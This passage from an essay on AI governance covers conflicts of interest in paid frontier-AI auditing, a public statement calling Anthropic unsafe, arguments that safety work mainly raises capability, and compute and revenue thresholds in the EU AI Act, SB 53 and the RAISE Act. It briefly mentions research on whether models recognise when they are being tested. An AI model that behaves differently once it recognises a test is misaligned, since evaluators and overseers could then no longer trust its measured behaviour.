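Another weakness is that the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from the companies they audit. They describe four levels of assurance, but think only the lower two are feasible so far. The highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. Some of these co-authors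 work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing.

### Can a safety company race?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if safety required it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what a safe company would do.

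Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October. He cited the company's support for a California safety law, its strict filters against biological misuse, its delay of a model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. These decisions cost Anthropic money, as thezvi agrees, and they are evidence of good faith. But they don't rebut the charge about self-improvement, because a company can do all of this and still speed up the race.

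Critics also argue that safety research makes AI more capable. Kroll and colleagues think many safety techniques mainly improve how well a model works. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can report progress on safety by building a more capable model. Even a real safety improvement can lead to more accidents. If a technique halves the accidents per task but makes AI useful enough that people give it three times as many tasks, total accidents rise by half.

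Overlap between safety and usefulness isn't always bad. Engineers at NACA studied ice and lift in the same programme, and better aircraft didn't threaten people on the ground the way better hacking models threaten hospitals. Some AI safety work, such as checking whether a model recognises tests, also adds little to what the model can do. Developers reply that they need to build the most advanced models to study them, and Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". That is partly true, but METR can now study Anthropic's best models without building any of its own.

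### How laws choose which AI to watch

Lawmakers have to decide which developers owe the public extra care. Three laws do it mainly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, sometimes together with the developer's revenue:

| Law | Training threshold | Revenue threshold | Some of the duties |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
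| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Critics object that these numbers measure danger only indirectly. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in one year could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²³. The new model would be just as dangerous but far below the European threshold. A small model that is good only at designing viruses might never reach the threshold. Revenue is a poor guide too, since a company that gives its model away may earn little.

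The thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts, and the revenue limit spares small companies the cost of the heaviest duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests it is dangerous, but this depends on someone noticing the model first.

Governments regulate risk more directly in other industries. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that they commonly define an acceptable level of risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and developers must show that they meet it. For an airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Lawmakers can't yet enforce an equivalent for AI, because nobody can measure the failure rate.

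The EU's law also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. Strict rules can therefore apply to a hospital's triage model even if it is a simple regression that a laptop could train in seconds.
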